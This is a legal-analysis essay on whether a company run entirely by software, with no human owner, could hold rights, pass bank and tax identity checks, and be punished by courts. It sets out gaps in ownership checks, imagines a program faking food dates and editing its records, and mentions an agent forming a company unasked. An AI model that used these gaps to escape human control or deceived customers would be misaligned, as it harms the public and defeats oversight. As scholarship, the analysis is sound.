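In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register the copyright in *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture made by a system he calls the Creativity Machine. He named the machine as the only author and himself as the owner (Sterne Kessler, *Cert Denied, But One Thing Is Cert-ain*). The Copyright Office refused because no human had made the picture, and a federal appeals court in Washington agreed in 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on 2 March 2026, without comment (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence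 authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

The refusal leaves the appeals court's ruling in place without deciding whether it was right. Schneider (2026), in *The Final Word?*, calls the refusal the end of the road for Thaler "at least for now". Thaler had already lost a similar argument about patents in 2022, when another federal appeals court held that an inventor must be human.

These cases don't stop a company from owning copyrights and patents. Companies often buy them, and American law treats an employer as the author of what its human staff write in their jobs. But if no human made the picture, there is no copyright for Thaler, Kestrel or anyone else to own.

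A vending business would lose little by having no copyright in work its software creates. If Kestrel's program designed a logo, Kestrel could still use trademark law to stop a rival from passing off machines as Kestrel's. A publisher run entirely by software would be much worse off, because anyone could copy its books. A software company run the same way could keep its code secret, but it could not use copyright to stop people from copying the code if it leaked.

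### Whether company rights need people behind them

Reyes opens with Meir Dan-Cohen's story of Personless Corporation, which buys back its own shares until it has no owners, fires its employees and hands its management to computers. It supported political candidates when people ran it and continues to do so afterwards. Dan-Cohen argued that the change made little difference to the corporation's legal status. His argument is easy to accept when the corporation signs a contract to supply widgets but harder when it supports an election campaign.

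The best authority for the view that the rights depend on people is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores, Inc.* (2014). A family that owned a chain of craft shops objected on religious grounds to paying for certain contraceptives in its employees' health insurance. The Court held that a federal statute protecting the religious freedom of any "person" covered the family's company. It explained why the law treats companies as persons: "the purpose of this fiction is to provide protection for human beings".

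For example, the Court said that protecting a company from searches guards the privacy of its employees and others connected with it. It also said that requiring the government to pay for property it takes protects everyone with a financial stake in the company, and that religious freedom protects the people who own and control it.

If a judge applied this reasoning to Kestrel, some rights would disappear and others would shrink. Kestrel could not claim religious freedom, because it has no owner whose religion a law could burden. But it could keep some protection for the sake of the people it deals with, since a search of its server might expose the private details of contractors and customers, and a government that seized its machines without paying would hurt its creditors.

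The Court added that without the people who own, run and work for them, corporations "cannot do anything at all". Bayern published his first paper on memberless companies in the same year. If his method for creating them works, the Court's statement is no longer true, and a court could not reject Kestrel's claims just by repeating it.

Chesterman (2026) similarly argues in *From Slaves to Synths?* that companies are groups of humans, to whom one can ultimately trace a company's decisions, whereas AI systems are things that humans made. He is arguing against making AI systems legal persons in their own right, but the contrast applies equally well to a company that has lost all its humans.

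Reyes reaches much the same result by testing three theories of what a corporation is. On the aggregate theory, it is a group of people who keep their rights when they act together. This theory fails for an entity run wholly by software because "there are no natural persons to aggregate". On the real entity theory, a corporation is a separate entity with its own presence in society. Reyes thinks this theory fails too, because before the state created the entity, the software was only somebody's property or tool. That leaves the artificial entity theory, on which a corporation exists because the state allows it to, and the state can limit what it does.

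Reyes's argument is weakest where she rejects the real entity theory. Fenwick Maps was only a storeroom of maps before Ruth filed her certificate, and nobody thinks this counts against it. Reyes accepts that Amazon is a real entity because people treat it as more than the sum of its parts. People might treat a vending network the same way after it had traded for twenty years. The lack of human members is a better reason to give the entity fewer rights than the way it began.

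She proposes "Limited Personhood", which would give such entities enough legal status for an injured customer to sue them, but few of the rights that humans have. If an entity neglected the formalities of company law, a court could treat it as the property of its developers, who would then lose the protection of limited liability. A legislature could adopt much of this for the powers it grants to these entities by statute, but it could not pass a statute to withdraw constitutional rights that the courts held an entity to have.

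*Citizens United* provides the strongest support for the argument that an entity without human members could claim free speech rights. The U.S. Supreme Court held, quoting a 1978 case, that political speech does not lose protection "simply because its source is a corporation". It reasoned that voters must be free to get information from diverse sources, and that a state may not require corporations to give up free speech in exchange for benefits such as limited liability. Part of the opinion does rely on people, however, since it describes corporations as "associations of citizens".

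None of those arguments depends on the company having a member. Voters could still hear Kestrel's message after Marta leaves. *Taking Personhood Seriously* (Raz, 2023) quotes the legal historian Adam Winkler, who observed that corporate personhood is "entirely missing" from the opinion and that the opinion instead stresses the rights of shareholders and listeners. Kestrel has no shareholders, but it could still rely on the listeners' rights.

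Some critics think the law went wrong long before software was involved. *Citizens United and the Paradox of “Corporate Speech”* argues that a person's right to join with others gradually became a right of the association itself, without anyone acknowledging the change. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* argues that the law has moved towards protecting messages rather than the people who send them. The critics regret these changes, but if they have described them correctly, Kestrel's claim is stronger.

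Sunstein (2024) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* that restrictions on AI can raise serious free speech problems when they affect human speakers or listeners. He considers it a separate, unanswered question whether AI "as such" has constitutional rights. Kestrel would not need to answer that question, because the claim would belong to the company, not the program.

For speech, the case for letting an ownerless company keep the right seems stronger than the case against, because there are always listeners. For religion, the case for keeping it is very weak. Searches and property fall in between, and the result would probably depend on whether a contractor, customer or creditor stood to lose. A state could avoid the whole problem by refusing to allow ownerless companies. The rule against demanding the surrender of speech limits the conditions a state can attach to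 a company, but it does not require a state to offer companies without members.

### Four things Kestrel might try

Suppose Kestrel needs more computing power and its program orders servers from a cloud provider for $900 a month. Kestrel clearly has the power to rent them, but the part of Marta's operating agreement about leases covers only floor space. Unless another clause covers servers, the provider would have the same difficulty as the hospital with the $400 lease. Kestrel also needs a way to pay, which may mean a bank account. If it misses a payment, the provider can switch off the servers, possibly including the one that runs the program, without going to court.

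Next, the program hires Nadia, a freelance designer, for $3,000 to draw artwork for the machines. The artwork can have a copyright because she is human. Since she is not an employee, she normally keeps that copyright unless she signs it over in writing. If the program doesn't get this transfer, Kestrel will probably have permission to use the artwork on its machines but no right to stop a rival from copying it. If Kestrel doesn't pay her, Nadia can sue the company, but it has no owner she can complain to.

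A gym then refuses to pay the $2,400 it owes for a machine in its lobby. Kestrel can sue in its own name, but American courts generally require a company to appear through a licensed lawyer, with exceptions in many small claims courts. The lawyer Bayern suggests keeping on retainer could not bring the suit, because that lawyer may only respond to lawsuits. Kestrel would have to hire another, who might reasonably want to know which human can give instructions or agree to a settlement.

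The gym's lawyer can also demand evidence from Kestrel under oath. A program can't swear an oath, so Kestrel would have to pay someone to study its records and testify on its behalf. If Kestrel didn't provide a witness, the judge could eventually dismiss the case. The gym might also argue that Kestrel dissolved when its last member left. Dissolution probably wouldn't cancel the debt, but it could lead to a dispute over who controls the lawsuit.

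A candidate for Congress promises to remove vending machines from veterans' hospitals, and the program spends $5,000 on an advertisement against her. The operating agreement must allow this spending. The program must not plan the advertisement with her opponent's campaign, or the law may treat the money as a contribution. Kestrel must report the spending to the Federal Election Commission and pay a human to certify, under penalty of perjury, that it was independent. One of Hoel and Aguirre's companies in the Marshall Islands could not buy the advertisement, because federal law bars foreign companies from spending on American elections.

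If Kestrel got this far, Congress might ban election spending by any company that has no human owner. Kestrel would argue that the ban silenced a speaker because of its identity, and the government would reply that the company had no citizens in it to silence. A judge who followed the passages about voters in *Citizens United* would probably strike down the ban. A law that made Kestrel state in the advertisement that no human owns or directs it would be much more likely to be upheld, because *Citizens United* also upheld rules that make political advertisers identify themselves, and voters have an interest in knowing who is trying to persuade them.

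## Whether banks, registered agents and ownership rules would stop it

Kestrel would normally need a bank account to pay for that advertisement, and the bank would first require a tax number. Unlike the filing office, banks and tax officials ask who is in charge. How well this works depends on when they ask and whether they check that the human named is in charge or only that she exists.

### The filing office and the registered agent

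Ohio does not require an LLC to name its owners when it is formed. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Articles of organization* (2021), the LLC must give only its own name, the name and address of its statutory agent (Ohio's term for a registered agent) and the agent's signed acceptance. An older form from the Ohio Secretary of State (2019) required a member, manager or other representative to sign and to certify that they had the authority to do so. Marta could sign such a form truthfully, because she leaves only after the company exists. Neither Ohio nor Delaware makes LLCs file an annual report, so neither state's filing office would routinely learn that she had left.

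The registered agent knows slightly more, since a Delaware company must give its agent a human contact. Kestrel could truthfully name the lawyer it keeps on retainer. If Kestrel invented a name, the agent might not notice until it tried to forward a lawsuit. American law does not put formation agents under the anti-money-laundering duties that banks have, and an agent who earns a small yearly fee has little reason to investigate. (Delaware's draft would be stricter about who may act as agent for an AIC.)

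### Asking for an anonymous company

The best evidence on how firms that form companies behave comes from an experiment by the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, described in *Global Shell Games* (2014). Posing as consultants who wanted a company and some confidentiality, they sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries. Under international standards, these firms should establish who the real owner is.

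The researchers varied the emails at random. In the basic version, the customer came from a country with little corruption. Other versions suggested that the customer was a corrupt official or was financing terrorism, mentioned the international standards, or offered to pay extra to avoid the paperwork. The researchers then compared the documents the firms asked for.

In 48 percent of the replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent they did not ask for any identity documents. Firms in tax havens were stricter than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Mentioning the standards did not make firms more careful, and offering extra money made them less careful. Fewer firms answered the customer who looked like a terrorist, but those that did were often no more likely to ask for identification.

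The experiment measured what firms wrote in emails. The researchers stopped before forming any companies, so some firms might have asked for more later. Several countries have also tightened their rules since. The results matter less for Kestrel, because Marta can show a passport, than for LoPucki's prediction that software will form new companies to copy itself. If half of the firms a program emailed replied, and they behaved like the firms in the experiment, an average of one in ten emails would reach a firm that asked for no documents.

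### A tax number needs a living person

An American company gets its employer identification number (EIN) from the IRS, the federal tax agency. The application must name a "responsible party", generally the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. Since 2019, the responsible party has had to be a human with a Social Security number or an individual taxpayer number, so a company can no longer use its own EIN to obtain another. The IRS also refuses nominees, people who lend their names without controlling the company.

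Nossaman's *EIN Kleine Komplikation*, a law firm's note on the change, attributes the requirement to the IRS's wish to prevent fraud and reduce "zombie entities" that have no live person to contact. Kestrel would become a zombie entity only after Marta leaves, because she is the responsible party when she applies. The company then has 60 days to report a replacement, but it has nobody to report. If it doesn't report anyone, it keeps its number. The IRS can check that a name matches a Social Security number much more easily than it can check whether that person still runs a vending business.

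The rule is a bigger obstacle to copying. Kestrel cannot get an EIN for a sister company without a human applicant, and the IRS issues only one per responsible party per business day. One person would need about twenty years to get EINs for the five thousand companies imagined earlier, but a hundred people could do it in ten weeks. They would not have to be Americans, because the IRS's *IRM Procedural Update* (2026) covers foreign responsible parties who cannot get a US taxpayer number. Companies formed abroad may not need an EIN at all if they avoid American banks and taxes.

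Tax returns create a later problem. A single-member LLC's income normally goes on the member's own return, and once Marta has left, there is no such return. Before leaving, she could have chosen to have Kestrel taxed as a corporation, but an officer must sign a corporation's return. The tax authorities may take years to notice a missing return, though unlike the filing office, they expect to hear from the company every year.

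### What the bank asks, and when

Banks apply the strictest of the American checks. The federal rule, in the eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, makes a bank identify two kinds of people behind a company:

- each individual, "if any", who directly or indirectly owns 25 percent or more of it;
- a single individual with "significant responsibility to control, manage, or direct" it.

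A company without human owners can truthfully leave the first part blank, but it must name a person in control in the second. If a trust owns the company, the bank may record a corporate trustee as the owner, but it still needs the name of a person who controls the company. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, expects this person to be a senior official who is responsible for how the organisation is run and has access to information about its daily operations (*CDD Rule FAQs*).

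Suppose Kestrel applies to a new bank in June, three months after Marta's departure, and the program hires Colin to open the account. If Colin answers truthfully that software runs the company and no human can overrule it, the bank cannot complete its form and should turn him away. If he names himself as the person in control, the bank must verify his identity, and a photocopy of his driving licence may be enough. It does not have to verify that he runs Kestrel. FinCEN does not want customers to name "straw men", but it lets a bank rely on what the customer says unless the bank knows something that reasonably casts doubt on the answer. Colin may well get the account, but he will have lied to a bank in writing, and the police could arrest him for it.

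Marta can avoid the lie. She opens the account on 10 February, truthfully names herself as owner and controller, and withdraws from Kestrel on 1 March. Until this year, banks had to ask about ownership again whenever a company opened another account. FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026), an order of 13 February, removed that duty. A bank now has to identify owners when a company opens its first account there, when the bank learns facts that cast doubt on the earlier information, and when its own risk procedures require it. A routine account review does not by itself require the bank to ask.

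The bank must still watch for suspicious transactions. A vending company that pays the same wholesaler every week would attract little attention, but one that suddenly sent $30,000 abroad might get a call that somebody would have to answer. Many banks also do more than the minimum, and Kestrel's contract with its bank may require Kestrel to report Marta's departure. The bank check is therefore fairly good at stopping an honest applicant with no human in charge, weaker against a dishonest one, and weakest against a founder who leaves after opening the account.

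This rule does not require a lender that finances equipment and pays the seller directly to identify the borrower's owners, so Kestrel could buy more vending machines on credit without identifying any owners.

### The American register that Congress ordered

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 would have closed part of this gap. Under the original rules, a company had to report the humans who owned at least 25 percent of it or had substantial control over it, and to report changes, such as Marta's departure, within 30 days. FinCEN expected every company to have at least one person in substantial control, so Kestrel could not have met this expectation with an honest report. But FinCEN did not verify the reports, so a false name might have stayed on file for years.

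Hardly any of this remains. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States, and the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced on 11 August that the exemption was permanent. Randall (2026) reports in *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn* that FinCEN estimates the number of existing companies required to report has fallen from about 32.5 million to about 28,000, all of them foreign. FinCEN also plans to delete about 15 million earlier reports by February 2027.

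Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* explains that the states that sued on 27 October want the court to strike down both the 2025 and the 2026 rule. They also object to the deletion, because the act requires FinCEN to keep a company's information for at least five years after the company terminates, and an exempted company has not terminated. If the states won, Kestrel would probably have to report again, but nobody would know whether its report was true.

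Under the exemption, a company formed in Ohio does not have to report any owners, but a Marshall Islands company that registers to do business in Ohio must still report its foreign owners. In Hoel and Aguirre's scenario, anyone who wanted to avoid reporting would therefore form the company in the United States.

States have done little to replace the federal register. New York's LLC Transparency Act took effect in January 2026, but it borrows its definitions from the federal law, so it initially covered only LLCs formed in other countries. The District of Columbia asks companies to name anyone who holds more than 10 percent or controls daily operations, but a founder can form the company elsewhere.

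Bank files are now the main place where an American investigator might find a human name. The August rule left the banks' duties unchanged, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* by Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues. FinCEN must still revise those duties to fit the smaller register. If the revision dropped the requirement to name one human in control, Kestrel could truthfully answer every question on the bank's form.

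### Registers in Britain and the European Union

Britain has a public register of people with significant control, mainly those who hold more than 25 percent of a company's shares or votes. Suppose Kestrel LLC, an American company, owns all of Kestrel Ltd, a British one. Kestrel Ltd normally cannot list an American LLC on this register, so it must look for a human with a majority stake in the LLC. It finds none and reports that it has no registrable person. Companies with many small shareholders correctly report the same thing, so an official would have no particular reason to examine this report more closely.

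Identity checks don't change that answer, because they make it harder to invent a person but do not establish that a real person controls the company. Since 18 November 2025, Britain has required new directors and people with significant control to prove who they are, and it gave existing ones a year to do the same. Priya, the human director, would have to verify her identity, but the entry for the owner would stay empty. Since 2024, the registrar has also been able to question and reject suspicious information.

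Land is harder to buy. If Kestrel LLC bought a British warehouse in its own name, it would have to join a separate register of foreign landowners. A foreign company with no beneficial owner must name its managing officers on that register and have a regulated firm verify the details, but Kestrel has no managing officers.

EU countries also keep registers. Under the present directives, a company that cannot identify an owner reports its senior managers instead, so Kestrel GmbH would enter Jonas, the managing director who signs the leases its program approves. Anyone reading the entry might assume that he owns or controls the company. A new EU regulation will improve this from 10 July 2027 by requiring such a company to declare that it has no beneficial owner, explain why, and list its senior managers separately. However, the EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access to the registers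 in 2022, and journalists and campaigners now have to show a legitimate interest.

### Who stood behind Manfred

On 1 May 2026 ClawBank, a project that builds financial tools for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a company without being directly instructed to. JBizNews identified the company as Aineko LLC, registered in Ohio. Da Costa reported in *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* that Manfred's account on X claimed a tax number and an insured bank account, and added "I do not need permission to exist".

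The tax application requires a living person as responsible party, and the State of Connecticut's *IRS Information* adds that an individual with authority to bind the company must sign it. The bank would also have needed a human in control of the company. If the claims about Manfred are true, either somebody let Manfred use their details or the forms were false.

Reporters have not established whose details they were. The most likely candidate is Justice Conder, ClawBank's founder. Claw Times describes him as the founder of Fraction Software LLC of Kent, Ohio, the state where Aineko was registered, and Rentier Digital writes that "Conder filled a form". Neither is a strong source, so this is an inference. Aineko's articles are a public record and should show who signed them and who agreed to be its agent, but the tax form is confidential.

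Manfred is good evidence that a program can complete the paperwork. According to Claw Times, Manfred received its tax number within seconds of applying online. But completing the paperwork is far from having a company with no human behind it. When two of ClawBank's agents signed a contract with each other in July, Conder told Unchained that he had given them a single goal, to find another legal entity and "buy or sell something".

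The financial firm Meow is more open about the human's role. *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026) describes its service, launched on 28 May, through which an AI agent forms a company, opens an account, issues a card and sends an invoice in one conversation. A human must still take part, although the Miami Herald wrote of the firm's wider platform that banks had wanted a human to sign and "that lock just came off". *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* (Crawford, 2026) lists four questions the operator must answer, about the entity type, state, name and beneficial owner. The operator then proves her identity through Plaid, a verification service, and the money goes into an account at Grasshopper Bank. By default the agent cannot move money on its own, and the human sets its limits.

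Meow serves humans who own companies, so it does not help a company that has no owner when it applies. It could help Marta, who would genuinely own her company when she opened the account. The service also makes Claudio Zucca's worry about thinly funded companies a more practical concern. Crawford recommends a separate LLC for each agent, partly because a customer who sues over one agent's mistake can then normally reach only that LLC's assets. He estimates that each company takes fifteen minutes to set up, although the limit on tax numbers would restrict one operator to one new company a day.

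### Doing without a bank

A program doesn't need a bank to hold cryptocurrency, which was Bayern's starting point in 2014. Coinbase, a large American exchange, now offers a tool for giving AI agents their own digital wallets. White responded in *Coinbase must be concerned I'm at risk of running out of material* with a mock instruction telling any such agent to send her all its assets. The risk is real because text that an AI agent reads can sometimes redirect it, and most cryptocurrency payments are irreversible.

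How far a wallet can replace a bank depends on the business. The backup service that Bayern imagined could charge its customers in stablecoins, tokens designed to stay worth one dollar each, and pay for disk space the same way, so it might never need a bank. Kestrel's customers, however, pay with cards and coins. Card payments go through a processor that checks who its client is and normally pays into a bank account, and somebody has to collect the coins and deposit them. The hospital and the snack wholesaler will probably want to be paid in dollars too.

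Kestrel could change tokens into dollars at an exchange, but exchanges have to identify their customers. In the United States, this check is somewhat looser at most crypto exchanges than at banks. FinCEN's rule on company owners applies to banks, credit unions, mutual funds and certain brokers, but not to money transmitters, the category that includes most crypto exchanges. Money transmitters must still run their own anti-money-laundering programmes. Kestrel could also pay Colin in tokens to settle its bills from his own account, and his bank would then check Colin rather than Kestrel.

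The company that issues a stablecoin can usually freeze it, which gives the company some of the control a bank has. Bitcoin has no issuer to freeze it, but its price moves too much for a business with fixed rents to hold comfortably. Cryptocurrency therefore removes the need for a bank mainly for companies that both earn and spend online.

### What would show that the checks work

The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that the checks work, because a company that had passed them would have no reason to announce it. Manfred's publicity came from a firm with a product to sell.

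A regulator could get better evidence by repeating the *Global Shell Games* experiment with real companies. Testers might form a hundred LLCs, open a bank account for each while its founder was still the owner, and then have the founders leave. They would record how many banks noticed within a year and what alerted them. They would also apply for accounts for another hundred companies whose founders had already left, answering truthfully for half and naming a hired person who didn't run the company for the other half.

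Refusal rates in the second group would have to be very high, because a program can keep applying. If fifty banks each had a 95 percent chance of refusing a company and decided independently, the chance that at least one would accept it would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. The true figure could be much lower, because banks often use similar checks. The first group would be the more important test, because a founder who follows Bayern's steps never has to give a false answer.

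## Whether courts can punish or dissolve an entity with no human behind it

If Marta gets Kestrel Vending past the bank and then leaves, the courts are the main restraint left. Suppose Kestrel's machines show each sandwich's use-by date on a screen, and its program starts showing false dates to sell old stock. Several hospital visitors fall ill. Unless a prosecutor can connect the decision to Marta, nobody can be sent to prison for it. But most court remedies against companies act on property or on the people around a company, and do not depend on anyone inside it.

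### What each remedy acts on

A visitor who wins **damages** gets a claim on Kestrel's money. If Kestrel doesn't pay, a court can order its bank to hand over the balance, or have an officer seize and sell its machines. This doesn't require anyone at Kestrel to cooperate, but it works only if Kestrel owns something. Chesterman writes that damages against a driverless car that is its own legal person would be "an empty formality" if the car owned nothing. The state can collect a **fine** in much the same way, which may leave less for the visitors.

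An **injunction** is a court order to do something or stop doing it. It depends on a human more than any other remedy does, because judges enforce it by fining or jailing whoever disobeys. However, a federal injunction also binds a company's agents and anyone who knowingly helps the company break the order. Once notified, the people who restock the machines and the firm that hosts the program would have to stop helping the company break it.

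In a **receivership**, the judge appoints a person, called the receiver, to take over the company's property. This gives the company a human who can lawfully overrule the program while the appointment lasts. Kestrel's bank would follow the receiver's instructions, but she could not spend the company's cryptocurrency without the digital key, and the only copy might be on a server she cannot find.

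*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* relies on dissolution as the remedy, but somebody has to start the process and show grounds for it. Delaware's Attorney General can ask the Court of Chancery to cancel an LLC's certificate for abuse of its powers. The state also cancels the certificate if the LLC leaves its annual tax unpaid for three years, but a program could avoid this by paying on time. Neither kind of cancellation switches off the software, which, like LoPucki's ransomware, could hold bitcoin but not sign a lease.

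In a civil **forfeiture**, the government sues the property itself, so the defendant may be a truck or a sum of money. The government must connect the property to a crime, but it need not convict anyone. A claimant who contests the case in federal court must sign a claim under penalty of perjury. Kestrel would have to find a human willing to do that, so forfeiture may be easier against an ownerless entity than an ordinary one.

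A **sanctions listing** binds those who deal with the target rather than the target itself. When the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) lists a party, American banks must freeze its property and Americans must stop dealing with it. The main statute covers property in which a foreigner has an interest, so a company in the Marshall Islands is more exposed to a listing than Kestrel.

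*Human Indignity* describes how a company could make dissolution useless by creating a "suicidal corporation" that does something illegal for its creator and then ceases to exist. Victims would have to trace the money to the company that gained and prove that it was behind the act. Courts already do this with shell companies that humans run, though slowly.

### When a fine can deter

Numbers make Hoel and Aguirre's argument about fines and prison easier to judge. Suppose the false dates would earn Kestrel $100,000, with a 25 percent chance of being caught. Kestrel starts with $40,000, so the most it can lose is $140,000. Its expected loss is 0.25 × $140,000 = $35,000, so on average it gains $65,000. Even a $10 million fine would not change this result, because Kestrel cannot pay more than it has.

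A rival company has the same assets and a human owner, Gail. Limited liability caps her company's fine at the same amount. But suppose half the owners caught running this scheme go to prison, and Gail would give up $600,000 to avoid prison. That adds 0.25 × 0.5 × $600,000 = $75,000 to her expected cost, bringing it to $110,000, so the scheme is no longer profitable.

Let *G* be the gain, *p* the chance of being caught and *A* the assets the company had beforehand. A fine can deter only if *p*(*A* + *G*) is greater than *G*, so *A* must be greater than *G*(1 − *p*)/*p*. At a 25 percent chance, the company needs more than three times the gain at stake, or $300,000 here. A minimum capital rule could therefore provide some of the deterrence that prison provides for Gail. Better detection could too, although with only $40,000 at stake, the chance of catching Kestrel would have to exceed 71 percent.

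Dissolution would also cost Kestrel its future profits, so an established network worth $500,000 as a going concern has a good reason to obey the law. But if Kestrel can send $100,000 to its sister company, Plover, before anyone freezes the account, it can lose only $40,000, and its expected loss falls to $10,000.

The calculation also holds only if the software factors fines into its decisions, as Arbel and colleagues expect competent AI agents to do. A simpler program that follows fixed rules about rent and restocking would lose money to a fine but behave as before.

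### Serving a lawsuit through a chat box

American regulators have already sued an organisation with no officers. bZeroX LLC ran software on the Ethereum blockchain that let people make leveraged bets on cryptocurrency prices. In August 2021 it passed control to what became Ooki DAO, whose token holders voted on how to run the software. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates this kind of trading, alleged that the founders expected the transfer to put the software out of regulators' reach.

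The CFTC first had to deliver the lawsuit. According to the law firm Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence*, the CFTC said that the DAO had no physical address and no publicly identifiable people. It asked to use the DAO's public help chat box and online forum instead, and the court agreed. Outside groups objected that a DAO is unlike an ordinary business, so notice to a central point did not satisfy due process, according to Futures and Derivatives Law Report's *CFTC Brings First-of-Its-Kind Lawsuit Against a Decentralized Autonomous Organization* (2023). Judge William Orrick held that the DAO was an unincorporated association that knew about the case and had made a "strategic decision" to stay away.

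In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), Judge Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California entered a default judgment on 8 June 2023, after nobody had appeared for the DAO. He imposed a penalty of $643,542, the statutory $214,514 for each of three violations. He also permanently banned further violations and ordered the removal of the DAO's website, observing that this might be the only way to make the ban effective. According to Gray's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO with Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem*, the order extended to web hosts and domain registrars.

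The judgment was weakest where it depended on Ooki DAO to obey. The order names no individual who must pay the penalty. Taking down the website could work because hosts and registrars are ordinary businesses with addresses, but the contracts would remain on the blockchain for anyone able to use them without the site. Regulators had more success with the humans they could identify. Blockworks reported that the founders of bZeroX had to pay $250,000 in a September 2022 settlement.

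Ooki DAO is an imperfect test of an entity with no human behind it, because many people were behind it. Judge Orrick relied on the token holders' control of the software's keys. Software with no members and no registration might not count as an association. But Kestrel has a registered agent, so it would be easier to sue than Ooki DAO.

Registering abroad might not do much to keep an entity out of US courts. The US District Court for the Northern District of California asked only whether Ooki DAO had enough contact with the United States as a whole. It found that it did, because the DAO had American users, token holders voted in the country, and the founders promoted the software from there. A Marshall Islands company that sold to Americans could face the same reasoning under similar federal laws, though collecting the money would be a separate problem.

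### Software that nobody could own

The developers of Tornado Cash went further than Ooki's founders by giving up the power to change their software. Tornado Cash is a mixer. Users pay cryptocurrency into a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a different address, which hides the link between the two. In 2020 more than 1,100 people took part in a ceremony that permanently removed anyone's control over at least twenty of its smart contracts. North Korean hackers used the mixer to launder stolen money. OFAC added it to the sanctions list in August 2022, and six users sued.

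A federal appeals court ruled for them on 26 November 2024. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Willett (2024) began with the statute's text, which lets the president block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. Property is something a person can own, and an owner can normally keep others out. Nobody could alter or delete these contracts or stop anyone from using them, so they were not property.

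The Treasury replied that contracts and services also count as property under its regulations. The court answered that a contract needs two parties, and a user of this software dealt only with code. It also said the software was a tool rather than a service, because a service involves human effort. The lower court had compared the software to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin. Willett rejected the comparison because a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it.

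The court accepted that the listing had not stopped the software, since the contracts kept running and the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money. The court suggested that Congress might update the law, and did not decide whether Tornado Cash as an organisation was an "entity" that OFAC could list.

Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) reports that the Treasury chose not to appeal. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, according to its filing with the lower court in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2025). Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* explains that the Treasury argued the removal made the case moot and stressed how narrow the ruling was, while the plaintiffs insisted on a judgment.

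US authorities found it easier to act against Tornado Cash's developers than against its code. DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash* reports that the Treasury removed the website and the contracts from its sanctions list but not Roman Semenov, one of the developers. Another developer, Roman Storm, stood trial in New York, where a jury convicted him in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. The business moved more than $1 billion in dirty money, according to the IRS's *Founder of Tornado Cash crypto mixing service convicted* (2025). The jurors could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions, according to Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025).

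The appeals ruling would do little for Kestrel, because Kestrel exists to own things. It is a named legal person that owns its machines, server and bank balance, along with any code Marta transferred to it. A founder who wants software that nobody can own has to keep it outside the company, where it has none of the company's powers. She could try to combine the two by running the business through Kestrel and storing its savings in a contract that nobody controls. A court could then close the business but might never recover the savings.

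### Proving what a program intended

Many claims against Kestrel would not require proof of intent. The visitors could sue for negligence or argue that the food was defective, and regulators can punish many food safety offences without proving intent. But to prove fraud, the prosecutor must show that the false dates were deliberate, and Kestrel has no employee whose intent could count as the company's.

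A prosecutor can look for intent in the humans. If Marta told the program to sell old stock regardless of the label, the case is mainly about her. If she only told it to maximise profit, the prosecutor must rely on the program's records. An entry noting that inspectors come on the first Monday of the month, followed by false dates from every first Tuesday, would persuade most juries of intent. Even without the entry, the pattern of dates suggests a purpose, and courts have always inferred what people intended from what they did.

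Software can also provide evidence that a human suspect can't. An expert could rerun the program with the same information, once with an inspection due and once without, and compare what it does. The test needs the exact version of the model, which its developer may have retired, and outputs can vary between runs. Kestrel might also have edited its own records.

The harder problem is whether a judge would call any of this intent. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Arbel and colleagues cite, describe AI systems as risky agents without intentions. They would have courts judge these systems by objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done. That would suit a claim for damages better than a fraud charge, which requires intent. A legislature could instead presume the intent, as Delaware's draft does for its AI companies. Hoel and Aguirre want to protect the records themselves.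 According to Markovic, they would ban AI reasoning that people cannot read and put more of the liability on developers who build opaque agents.

### Making the founder, the developer or the host pay

If Kestrel's account is empty, the visitors will look for someone else to sue, most obviously Marta. California law makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee notes in its analysis of a bill called AB 316. The visitors could argue that Marta was careless to launch a food business that nobody would have the power to correct, and use her permanent exit, which makes Kestrel autonomous, as evidence against her.

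Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 (Civil Code section 1714.46) has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If Marta wrote the program, she cannot argue that it acted on its own. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result without a special statute in 2024, when it rejected Air Canada's argument that a chatbot was responsible for what it told a customer.

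The law does not make her liable, however. The law firm Baker McKenzie points out that defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and comparative fault (how much of the blame belongs to others). Marta might say that when she left, nobody could have predicted false dates three years later. *Law at the Speed of AI* answers that the harm need only be of a foreseeable kind, and that unpredictable behaviour is part of the foreseeable risk now that there are published incidents of AI agents exceeding their instructions. That argument is strong against someone who launches a general-purpose AI agent today, but weaker against someone who launched a simple restocking program.

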